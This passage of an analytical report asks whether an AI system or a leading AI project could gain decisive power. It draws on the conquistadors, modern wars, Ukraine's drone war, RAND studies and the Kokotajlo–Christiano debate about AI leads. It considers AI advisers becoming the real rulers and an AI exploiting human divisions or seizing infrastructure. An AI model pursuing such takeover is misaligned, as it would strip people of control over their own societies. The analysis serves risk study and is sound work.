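In most of the Spanish conquests, local auxiliaries outnumbered the Spaniards and went into battle ahead of them, according to Restall and Fernández-Armesto's *Los conquistadores* (2013). The conquistadors hardly mention these auxiliaries in their own writings. Every conquistador had to report his services to the king and hoped for an office or a pension in return, so he had good reason to describe his own bravery and leave out everyone else's. Much of the impression that a handful of men conquered an empire comes from these reports.

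Publishers Weekly's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes Restall's view that Cortés's allies had their own political aims, and that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples. The Tlaxcalans wanted to destroy Aztec power, and they succeeded. Others have shared Restall's view. Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a fairly critical review of the same book, complains that earlier historians had already made many of his points.

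Allies also helped in the other two campaigns. Pizarro arrived just after a civil war and found Incas willing to work with him. Albuquerque could use Cochin as a base because its ruler was an enemy of Calicut, the leading port on that coast.

Suppose two leagues of cities can each raise 100,000 warriors, and 1,000 foreigners join one of them. If each foreigner is worth ten local warriors, they add 10% to their league's strength, which could easily decide an even war. If the leagues united against the foreigners, they would have 20 times the foreigners' strength, so the foreigners' power depends almost entirely on the leagues fighting each other.

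Kokotajlo accepts most of this. In his talk, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. But if local people did most of the fighting, it is puzzling that the Spaniards ended up in charge. Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler played the Spanish factions against each other and won. He answers that the reason was partly cunning but mostly "other things", which he doesn't explain.

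Spain itself was probably one of them. Hennessy estimates that between 200,000 and 250,000 Spaniards had emigrated to the Americas by the end of the century. Cortés's 500 men were the advance party of a much larger force, which kept arriving while the local population collapsed.

### Experience and diplomacy

Kokotajlo guesses that experience had made the conquistadors better than their opponents at strategy and diplomacy. The Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean before they reached Mexico. Pizarro's capture of Atahualpa closely resembled what Cortés had done to Moctezuma. Very few of the men at Cajamarca had fought in Europe, but half of Lockhart's sample were veterans of the Americas. Portugal had been exploring the African coast since 1415, according to Publishers Weekly's *Conquerors*, so Albuquerque could draw on about 90 years of practice. The Incas,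 by contrast, seem to have known nothing about the fall of the Aztecs eleven years earlier.

Experience therefore works as an explanation for all three campaigns. But the Incas mainly lacked information. However clever Atahualpa's advisers were, they could hardly have guessed that 168 strangers would try to kidnap him with his army camped nearby, but a short report from Mexico would have warned them.

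The evidence for great diplomatic skill is weaker. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors knew when they could break their word and which outrages people would put up with. Yet the festival massacre set off a revolt that nearly destroyed Cortés's army, and the Spaniards later provoked their own puppet emperor into rebelling. Publishers Weekly notes that the Portuguese refused to compromise or to respect local customs.

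The Spaniards also fought each other. Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro fell out over the spoils, and both men died in the feud that followed. Kokotajlo reasonably sees this infighting as evidence that even disunited attackers can win, but it hardly suggests that they were master diplomats. Attributing their victories to skill also risks being circular if the main evidence for that skill is that they won.

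### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. Three conquerors from the same small region defeated three separate powers within about 30 years, and he doesn't believe the conquistadors had many failures. He already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar story elsewhere, and came across Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching. But a search for successful conquerors will mostly turn up successes, even if many other attempts failed.

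When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he thought that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Hunger killed many of them, but so did the people they attacked. The Calusa of Florida killed Juan Ponce de León in 1521, according to Macmillan. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded a settlement on the coast of Georgia in 1526, and sickness and hostile neighbours soon destroyed it. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with 400 people, of whom four survived. *The Western Invasion* attributes the failures in Florida to the resistance of peoples such as the Timucua and Apalachee, who often faced hundreds of men with guns, horses and armour.

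Several of these leaders were veterans. Ponce de León had conquered Puerto Rico, and Narváez had commanded the force that Cortés defeated in 1520. Hernando de Soto is the most useful comparison, because he had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men, over three times as many as Pizarro had taken to Peru. He spent three years looking for another rich empire and died without finding one. Soto had more men and more experience than Pizarro, and much the same weapons, so the difference in their results must come largely from the places they invaded.

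Hennessy's survey also shows that resistance varied widely. The Aztec and Inca heartlands fell quickly, but the Araucanians of southern Chile held out until the 1880s. In northern Mexico the Spaniards fought the nomadic Chichimecs for 40 years and made peace only by conciliating them. Conquering Yucatán also took 40 years of guerrilla war. In an empire, invaders could capture the emperor and give orders through him, and could recruit subjects who resented paying tribute. Neither method was possible against scattered bands of hunters, who had no emperor and paid no tribute.

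But a lack of central government did not always protect people. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada set out with about 800 Spaniards in 1536 to explore the interior of Colombia. Hunger and disease killed three quarters of them on the way. The remaining 197 lived for two years among the Muisca, a settled people with no single ruler. Restall and Fernández-Armesto report that none died in battle there. Jiménez de Quesada set rival chiefs against each other while the Muisca fed his men. Decades later he led another expedition, in which nearly 500 Spaniards and 1,500 local people died.

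The Portuguese had failures too. Francisco de Almeida won a major naval battle off India in 1509, but when he stopped near the Cape of Good Hope on his way home the next year, Khoikhoi herders killed him and about 60 of his men. Chinese fleets drove off Portuguese ships near Canton in 1521 and 1522. According to HistoryNet, China was too strong for Europeans to challenge on its own territory, and they had to be cautious in Japan as well.

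Kokotajlo can still point out that the two largest empires in the Americas both fell, which is remarkable no matter how many smaller expeditions failed. But Pizarro turned back from two voyages down the same coast before he succeeded, and he could try again because the Incas did not yet see him as a threat.

### What carries over to AI

The conquests are good evidence that a newcomer can win without being stronger than everyone else combined. A small force can win if its opponents fear each other more than they fear it, even if it depends on some of them to survive. When the Spaniards reached Tlaxcala in 1520, exhausted and wounded, the Tlaxcalans could have killed them, and some leaders wanted to accept an Aztec offer of alliance. The Tlaxcalans instead fed the Spaniards and helped them return.

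An AI would need electricity and computers much as the Spaniards needed food. This dependence might not keep it under control, because a government or company that was losing to a human rival might go on supplying an AI it distrusted. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a war in which the side with AI advisers beats the side without them, and somehow by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

The conquests can't show how much difference intelligence would make, because it hardly differed between the two sides. Nobody supposes that the Spaniards were cleverer than the Aztecs or that the Portuguese were cleverer than their opponents in India. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give an AI the same benefits that experience gave the conquistadors. He adds that if they had no advantage in cunning or experience, his conclusion is even stronger, since they won without one. But if they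 won because of divisions and disease among their opponents, a cleverer attacker facing healthy and united ones might achieve very little.

The balance of information could also differ. Cortés knew little about Mexico when he landed, while an AI trained on human writing would know a great deal about people. But its makers can study copies of it, and they can also read how the Spaniards broke the treaties they had signed with their allies after the war and took control of the whole region.

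## Modern war between prepared armies

A modern army studies its likely enemies for years and equips itself to stop them, unlike the people the Spaniards fought in Mexico, who had never seen a horse or a cannon. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would often lose to such an army, and that many of its victories would bring heavy losses. He expects human-level AI to help the first country that deploys it, but much less than predictions of a decisive strategic advantage suggest.

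Weisiger gives several reasons why superior intelligence may not be decisive in a war between prepared armies. Armies avoid being predictable, so no plan is certain to work against them. A brilliant planner could find the way through prepared defences with the fewest losses, but "the cheapest route would still be far from free". When a weapon gives one side a large advantage, the other side makes it their main target and soon develops a countermeasure. A country can also win every battle and still not get the political result it wanted.

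His point about predictability relies on mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random to limit what an opponent can gain by guessing. Suppose a defender has enough reserves to guard only one of two mountain passes. The attacker wins 80% of the time at an unguarded pass and 30% of the time at a guarded one. If the defender chooses by coin toss, the attacker wins 55% of the time at either pass, however long it thinks about the choice. But randomising doesn't stop an attacker from gaining by fighting better. If better coordination raised its chances to 95% and 60%, it would win 77.5% of the time.

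Weisiger also expects early military AI to have blind spots, as KataGo did. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe Chinese soldiers learning to disguise vehicles from an enemy's image-recognition software and to feed it false data. Blind spots will be harder to find in a war than in Go, though, because the enemy won't supply a copy of its system to practise on.

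### Friction

A plan can fail even if the enemy never guesses it. In *On War*, published from 1832, Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who had fought against Napoleon, called the reason "friction". Everything in war is simple, he wrote, but the simplest thing is difficult. He gave the example of a traveller who expects to finish a journey before dark, but finds no fresh horses at the next station and then bad roads. An army has many more such troubles because it is made up of individuals, any of whom can cause a delay.

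Suppose an attack needs ten battalions, and each will be anywhere from zero to five hours late, with every delay equally likely. The average battalion is two and a half hours late, but the last one arrives about four and a half hours late on average. A better planner might design an attack that needs only eight of the ten, which would cut the average wait to about 3.6 hours, though bad roads would still delay each battalion as much as before.

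Clausewitz also thought that most reports in war are uncertain and many are false, and that fear makes people believe bad news. A more intelligent commander can better judge which reports to trust, but can't replace a report that never arrived.

Machines would remove some friction, since they don't get tired or panic. Clausewitz thought only combat experience reduces friction much, and an AI could get something like that experience from millions of simulated battles. But a simulator includes only the kinds of friction its builders thought of.

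### France in 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940, although the Allies had more tanks and far more artillery. Weisiger uses this campaign as his main example of one great power outwitting another, and calls it a gamble.

Germany planned to attack the Netherlands and northern Belgium, draw the best Allied forces there, and send seven of its ten armoured divisions through the wooded hills of the Ardennes to the south. These divisions would cross the river Meuse and drive to the English Channel, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium. Germany had originally planned a more conventional attack through Belgium, but reconsidered after an officer carrying parts of that plan crash-landed there in January.

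The Germans had intercepted French radio messages and were fairly confident that the Allies would advance into Belgium. In their war games, an intelligence officer played the French commanders and made them react slowly, as he expected the real ones to do. But the Germans did not know whether the French would notice the main attack in time. Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, wrote that he would stick with the plan even if it had only a 10% chance of success, because nothing else could destroy the enemy.

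The attack could have failed. About 41,000 vehicles had to use four routes through the Ardennes, and at one point traffic was backed up for some 250 kilometres. Allied pilots saw the columns, but their commanders did not act on the reports. Heavy bombing of those roads might have stopped the attack before it reached the Meuse. Weisiger adds that if the Allies had understood the plan sooner and moved forces south from the Low Countries, they could have encircled the attackers.

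The French were intelligent enough to foresee this. In 1938 General Gaston Prételat ran a map exercise in which German forces reached the Meuse through the Ardennes in 60 hours. In 1940 they took about 57. His superiors had thought him too pessimistic, and when the attack came, reservists with unfinished bunkers were holding the river near Sedan. The Germans could build their plan around the French advance into Belgium because it was so predictable, which counts against Weisiger's claim that armies quickly learn to avoid predictability.

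Skill mattered most once the fighting began. German officers could act without waiting for orders, while French orders might take a day or two to reach the front and produce any movement. At Sedan, a French counterattack that might have started on the evening of 13 May began the next morning, after German tanks had crossed the river. Later the German high command twice told its leading tanks to pause because it feared for their flanks, but Heinz Guderian, who led the main thrust, kept some of his units advancing.

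A single victory can't show how good the odds were. If one historian thinks the plan had a 10% chance and another thinks 60%, its success favours the second estimate by six to one, but neither is supported by much evidence. In 1941 Germany gambled again with many of the same commanders, this time on destroying the Soviet army within months. The Soviet Union had more room to retreat and more men to replace its losses, and the invasion stalled outside Moscow.

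Weisiger concludes that an AI might identify the best gamble, but that it would still be a gamble. That seems right, though identifying the best gamble is valuable. Halder was willing to accept a 10% chance of success because he saw no better option. Planners who could tell a plan with a 10% chance from one with a 60% chance would start fewer hopeless wars and win more of the wars they did start.

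### When numbers beat quality

Better planning is one way to make up for having fewer soldiers, and better weapons are another. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how much better they would need to be. Suppose each unit in a force of size A destroys enemy units at a rate a, and each unit in a force of size B does so at a rate b. If every unit can fire at any enemy unit, A loses units at the rate bB and B loses them at the rate aA. The two forces are evenly matched when

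aA² = bB²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs nine times the effectiveness per unit to break even. Under Lanchester's linear law, two forces are evenly matched when numbers multiplied by effectiveness per unit is the same for both, so three times the effectiveness is enough.

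If 1,000 units fight 3,000 until one side has none left, the results are:

| Effectiveness per unit of the smaller force | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the enemy's | Larger force wins with about 2,830 left | Larger force wins with 2,000 left |
| 3 times | Larger force wins with about 2,450 left | Both forces destroy each other |
| 4 times | Larger force wins with about 2,240 left | Smaller force wins with 250 left |
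| 9 times | Both forces destroy each other | Smaller force wins with about 670 left |

The square law suits open battles with aimed fire, such as those between ships or aircraft that can all see each other. The linear law suits fighting in a narrow pass, where soldiers fight one at a time. It also suits artillery firing blindly into an area, because more soldiers in the area give the shells more to hit. Defenders who hide and spread out can therefore make the square law fit a battle less well.

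Neither law fits real battles well. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested the basic laws on daily records from Kursk and the Ardennes, two of the largest battles of the Second World War, and found that none fitted particularly well or did consistently better than the others. Real armies also retreat long before their last unit is destroyed, and their effectiveness changes from day to day.

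The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the square law in a January 2026 study of AI and war. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's example of Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51. Three times as many P-51s would have offset that advantage. In a modern version, 950 simple drones beat 300 autonomous fighters with the same ninefold advantage. The contest is close, since the fighters would break even against 900 drones. The drones win "every time", as ScienceBlog puts it, only because the equations leave out luck.

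RAND also estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. Under the square law, each J-20 would need to be about 22 times as effective as a robotic fighter to match a robotic force bought for the same money. This puts a cleverer side with a few excellent machines at a disadvantage. But an AI that can pilot aircraft also makes large numbers cheaper, so the cleverer side may be the one with more aircraft. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that cheap unmanned systems could let the American military defeat a major power that has larger forces.

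### Iraq's mistakes

The 1991 Gulf War shows how much a better army can achieve against a poorly prepared one. About 795,000 American-led coalition troops drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in less than six weeks and lost about 240 people in the fighting. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle notes that even the most accurate published forecast had overestimated the coalition's losses threefold.

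Biddle doesn't think technology alone explains this. American Marines with tanks from the 1960s also suffered very few losses. At the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a highly skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet tanks nearly always beat American units in modern ones. The Iraqis hadn't all stopped fighting, either. About 2,000 of their tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard stayed and shot back.

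At 73 Easting, three troops of American cavalry attacked a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. They and neighbouring units destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed their positions and didn't stop shells. Their forward posts sent no warning. Many crews had learned to leave their tanks during air raids, and some seem to have run for the shelters when the ground attack began.

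Researchers rebuilt the battle in a computer and refought it with some of these conditions changed:

| Iraqi mistakes | American forces | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
| No warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Both | No heat-sensing sights | 16 |
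| Both | No such sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Both | Strung-out formation | More than 25 |

The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles, so almost 50 losses would have been a disaster. Biddle concludes that advanced technology makes a defender's mistakes more damaging but helps far less against a defender who avoids them. With heat-sensing sights, for example, a crew can see a tank through a sandstorm but not one hidden below ground.

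The simulation depends on its assumptions, and nobody can rerun the real war to check its results. The political scientist Daryl Press disagreed with Biddle, arguing that either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough on its own. Biddle's account also doesn't explain why particular armies fight badly, often for political reasons. For example, dictators who fear a coup may promote loyal officers over capable ones.

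Biddle's finding suggests that a careful human army could deny a superintelligent attacker most of its advantage, as strong chess players do by keeping the position simple. But Biddle's careful defenders made few mistakes that human attackers could exploit. A superintelligence might find as many in a good army as human attackers found in the Republican Guard.

### Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested how much new technology changes war when both sides can adapt. Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, argued that change had been gradual, although many commentators had predicted soon after the 2022 invasion that drones would transform war. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) also described gradual change, partly because each side kept copying and countering the other.

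Both sides in Ukraine learned to jam the radio signals between a drone and its operator. A soldier in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* describes a drone that turns back when it loses its signal. His unit switches the jamming on and off to keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

In August 2024, after Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region, Russia began using large numbers of drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio link to jam. The Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that these drones helped cut the only supply road into the area, and Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. By mid-2025 Ukraine was making its own, and its military has since approved more than 80 designs. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie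 optycznym* reports that more than ten Ukrainian units now have a gun turret that finds and tracks fibre-optic drones by itself and fires when an operator presses a button.

The air war over Ukraine's cities has followed a similar course. Russia launched about 2,800 Shahed attack drones in 2023 and more than 41,500 in the first seven months of 2026, about 25 times as many per month, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. Ukraine couldn't afford to shoot them down with Patriot missiles at $3 million each, so from spring 2024 it developed small interceptor drones that cost around $2,000. Dawn's *Ukrainians say Nato lags in technological arms race* (2025) describes Ukrainian soldiers examining a captured Russian copy that was faster and cheaper to produce.

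Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, which by 2026 made up about half of its monthly production of 5,800. They have attacked Kyiv day and night since late summer. In October a machine-gun crew member outside the city said he had about five seconds to hit a target, according to The Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up*. On the ground, however, Russia captured much less territory in 2026 than before, and Ukraine won back some important positions, according to an analysis by Mykola Beleskov reported in Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council: Ukrainian drones stop Russian pressure on the front*. Beleskov partly credits drones that destroy Russian reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian units claim to have shot down over 400,000 drones of all kinds this year, but nobody has independently confirmed that figure.

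Some people still see a revolution, including Zagorodnyuk (2026), who argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that Ukraine is changing how modern armies fight. He and Biddle could both be right on this report's question, because a revolution that both sides join may give neither decisive power.

But the war in Ukraine may make countermeasures look more dependable than they are, because wars in which one side adapts too slowly tend to end quickly and leave less to study. In 2020, Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh found no adequate answer to Azerbaijan's Turkish and Israeli drones, and Azerbaijan won in 44 days. In air defence, countermeasures have sometimes taken longer to appear. Anti-aircraft missiles badly hurt Israel's air force in 1973, and the former Israeli general Ezer Weizman said two years later that the missile had folded the aeroplane's wing. *The Big Three Revisited*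 reports that Israel destroyed 19 Syrian missile batteries in 1982 without a casualty.

Russia and Ukraine also have engineers of similar ability, and both get help from abroad. Their war is good evidence about closely matched rivals, but not about how long an army would keep up with an opponent that was far better at designing weapons.

### RAND's four competitions

In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and six colleagues (2026) ask how AI would change four contests that recur in war. On quantity versus quality, they find that AI will favour numbers because uncrewed machines are becoming cheaper and more capable, although expensive systems will keep some roles.

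The second contest is between hiding and finding. AI will find targets faster by combining data from many sensors, but according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the RAND paper, armies can respond with better deception. RAND imagines software that runs decoys and fake radio traffic, and times troop movements for when no satellite is overhead.

ScienceBlog reports a mathematical argument for this, that combining information from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. But good approximate solutions may still be possible. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, and computers find nearly perfect routes for thousands of stops. RAND makes a stronger argument, that even a superintelligence can't analyse information it doesn't have. If an army hides 10 missile launchers among 90 decoys that the attacker's sensors can't tell from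 real ones, an attacker with 50 missiles will destroy five launchers on average, however intelligent it is. It can do better only if its sensors can detect some difference, such as in the decoys' heat or the tracks they leave.

RAND expects less change in the third contest, between central and dispersed command. Headquarters and local units each know things the other doesn't. RAND therefore expects armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to reach them, rather than have a single brilliant AI direct every unit or rely on swarms with no headquarters. The German officers at Sedan worked under something much like mission command.

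In the fourth contest, between cyber offence and defence, RAND thinks AI could help defenders more in the long run by writing software with fewer flaws, although some attacks will always succeed. An attacker who took over the defender's own security AI would gain extensive access. Weisiger thinks a cyberattack is the most likely way for an AI to far outperform people, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, because critical systems can stay disconnected from outside networks. Both wrote before AI systems broke into the most heavily protected of the UK government's simulated networks in December 2026. That result makes the next few years look more dangerous than RAND's long-run forecast might suggest.

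RAND advises the United States to assume that its opponents will be sophisticated and adapt, and not to rely on an unassailable lead in AI. These judgements are preliminary and concern a war between states that both have AI.

### Speed, scale and unknown weapons

AI has already made some military decisions much faster. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* states that an American system called Maven speeds up targeting decisions tenfold, and describes AI pilots in simulated dogfights making turns that a human body couldn't withstand. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces used AI to help plan their 2026 war on Iran, in which they struck more than 13,000 targets. Scharre's *Hyperwar* raises the possibility of a "singularity" in warfare, when battles move too fast for people to follow.

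Weisiger answers that much of this speed will be available well before human-level AI, so a rival without the most advanced systems would still have fast ones. He also expects any valuable system to draw so much fire that it wouldn't survive long. An army would have to replace its machines constantly, and the rate at which its factories could build them would limit how much it gained from better decisions.

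The best reply is that a countermeasure can come too late. Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones lasted less than a year, but that was long enough to help it retake Kursk. Suppose each new advantage lasts eight months before the enemy counters it. An army that introduces one every four months will have two in use at any time. If AI let it introduce one every month, it would have eight. This would require factories that could change products that quickly and an enemy that couldn't use AI to speed up its own countermeasures.

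Weapons that nobody has invented are harder to assess. Weisiger mentions a disarming cyberattack and sensors that reveal the whole battlefield, and admits that such weapons are almost by definition impossible to predict. His main reassurance is that nuclear-armed states could still retaliate, which doesn't help the many countries without nuclear weapons. Past countermeasures worked because the defenders survived the first use of a weapon and understood roughly how it worked. They might not do either with a weapon designed by a superintelligence. But someone would have to build and test it, and a large weapons programme is hard to hide.

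### After the battle

Weisiger's last argument is that military victory may not bring political control. American-led forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003. About 140 American troops died before the president declared major combat over on 1 May, and more than 4,000 died in the years of fighting that followed. In Afghanistan, the Taliban returned to power in 2021, after 20 years of war. Military weakness did not cause these American failures. Weisiger doubts that even perfectly worded propaganda could persuade people to act against their core interests. People might resist harder if they suspected that an AI had written the messages.

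However, the United States wanted to set up friendly governments and go home, and its voters could tire of the wars. A harsher occupier can get more of what it wants. After 1940, Germany controlled much of France for four years with the help of French officials and police, and lost it only when foreign armies landed.

An AI might also make occupation easier. A common rule of thumb is 20 or so soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants, or about 500,000 for Iraq's roughly 25 million people in 2003. The United States usually had about 150,000 troops there. Machines could fill that gap if the occupier could build enough of them. Most occupiers also need the local people to work and pay taxes, which gives those people some power to resist. An AI that ran its own mines, power stations and factories would not need the local people, but it would have to gain control of those facilities first.

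## A lead in AI between nuclear-armed states

A country with nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities. A state that hoped to dominate the world through AI would therefore have to disarm its nuclear rivals, or frighten them into giving way, before they caught up. Whether it could do so depends on how long it could stay ahead and what it could do to its rivals' weapons in that time.

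### A thirty-year lead, speeded up

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one AI project could come to dominate even if AI improves gradually. People who expect gradual improvement often assume that the leader's rivals would stay too close behind for that to happen. Kokotajlo considered Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated a 30% or greater chance that, in such a future, a single project would become able to take over the world.

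He argues from military history that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. He guesses, for example, that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than every country of 1910 put together, which would give it an expected score of 91%. He reasons that if a 30-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times faster.

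The 30-year figure is shaky. One reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910, because industry at the time could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before that happened, then accepted that he might be wrong. Another problem is that new weapons can remove the leader's old advantages. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made every older battleship obsolete, including those in Britain's own enormous fleet. Germany launched its first comparable ship two years later.

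No great power ever got 30 years ahead of the others, and Kokotajlo blames leaks. Britain passed laws against exporting its industrial secrets, but people took them abroad anyway. Samuel Slater, for example, memorised how the new spinning machines worked and sailed to America in 1789. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy. It could also use everything others publish while publishing nothing itself. Spies would not become 10 to 100 times faster, since they would still be people infiltrating human organisations. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

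He imagines the leading AI companies becoming secretive, with funding from investors or governments. The top company is a year ahead of the second, but leaks later cut its lead to six months. By then, he writes, six months would equal 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But 10 to 100 times six months is 5 to 50 years, so the lead would pass his 30-year test only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

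### The flaw he found

Kokotajlo later decided that a central part of the argument was wrong. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose AI researchers come up with 100 useful ideas a year, and the leading project has 100 that nobody else knows. That project is a year ahead. If progress speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

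If every project kept all its ideas to itself, this would happen automatically. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first. Real projects get most of their ideas from published work, which he compares to a strong wind pushing both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance between the cars grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

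Keeping a three-year lead while progress became ten times faster would be almost as hard for a project as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. A reader suggested that the number of secret ideas might matter more than the time, but the original argument would still fail. A one-year lead today contains far fewer ideas than a 30-year lead, and the project would still have to accumulate the additional ideas.

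Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough during very fast progress, and that leads of this length are common in technology today. He has given up the claim that the leader would have a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead. The more widely AI research is spread, the less likely he now thinks anyone is to dominate. But he guesses that a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably get far enough ahead. If so, the concentration of research matters at least as much as its speed.

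### Trade, imitation and coalitions

Christiano had objected to the argument on other grounds. A project that keeps its inventions to itself can't sell them to pay for chips and electricity. Its competitors can sell their inventions, buy each other's and invest the profits, so he expects the secretive project to fall behind. Kokotajlo pointed out that AI companies have survived for years without making a profit. Christiano answered that this was because they did not yet make anything very valuable. Once AI was making the economy much richer every year, he argued, a project living on its savings would soon be poor compared with its rivals.

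Another reader pointed out that a company can get around this by selling the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. But customers can learn from what the product does, and the profits would attract imitators. Kokotajlo himself doubted that anyone could take over the world just by selling things, because a company that successful would eventually be taxed, copied or nationalised.

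They also disagreed about what drives AI progress. Kokotajlo emphasised a few gifted researchers talking face to face, which would make progress fairly easy to keep secret and hard for a coalition to match. Christiano thought computing power, energy and data mattered more. If so, a project could have more computing power than everyone else combined only if it already accounted for a large share of the world's spending, and it would then look more like an alliance of states than a company. Christiano expected a coalition against a leader to look much like the ordinary world economy, with firms trading among themselves.

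Kokotajlo replied that a broad coalition would leak, so the leading company would go on benefiting from everyone else's research while possibly keeping its own secret. He also expected rivals to form two or three blocs of similar strength rather than all unite against the leader.

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about states than either had realised. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress sped up. A government can tax its whole economy to pay for a secret project, so it doesn't have to choose, as a company does, between selling its technology and hoarding it. Kokotajlo replied that companies might take control of a government from inside, through AI-powered lobbying and activism, instead of fighting it. That would give a company an army, but not the means to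 disarm other nuclear powers.

### How far behind are the rivals?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is just above the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. If progress were 90 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, four months would equal 30 industrial-era years. But this assumes that the gap would stay at four months as progress sped up, which Kokotajlo's own correction makes doubtful.

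The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between the United States and China, because Chinese companies, which make many of the strongest open models, also have closed and unreleased ones. Epoch AI compared the two countries and found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That comparison covers only models that the public can use. If an American company kept its best system secret for six months while Chinese companies released theirs at once, a measured gap of seven months would mean a real gap of 13.

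A state's position also depends on how many copies of a model it can run, so a country with ten times as many chips has an advantage over another with the same model. A country that builds a model first can still be slow to give it to its armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose research on earlier technologies with many uses, such as electricity, suggests that a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance.

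A gap in months also doesn't show how much the systems differ in capability, which matters if domination depends on that difference, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think plausible. At the current pace, being seven months behind usually means having a model that would have been the world's best not long ago. If AI began to improve itself much faster, a seven-month gap could be as large as the difference between a good engineer and a whole research institute.

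### Copying the leader

Rivals can shorten a lead by copying. One method is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. The leader can prevent this by keeping its best model private, but then it loses the money from selling access, which was Christiano's objection to secrecy.

Spies can also steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would protect a company against a major operation by a powerful state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. A stolen model can also be put to use sooner than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after it learned how the American bomb worked, but a country that steals a model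 can run it as soon as it has the chips.

A thief gets only the model as it was on the day of the theft. A rival that steals the leader's newest model once a year and can't improve it will be six months behind on average. If it steals the newest model every three months, the average falls to six weeks. The rival may also need the leader's engineers to get the most out of the model, and it won't have the leader's data centres.

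Copying therefore helps a rival match the quality of the leader's AI more than its quantity. That probably makes a lead of several years very unlikely while AI companies' security remains as it is. A leader that saw the danger could improve its security, but that would also slow its own researchers.

### Finding every submarine and launcher

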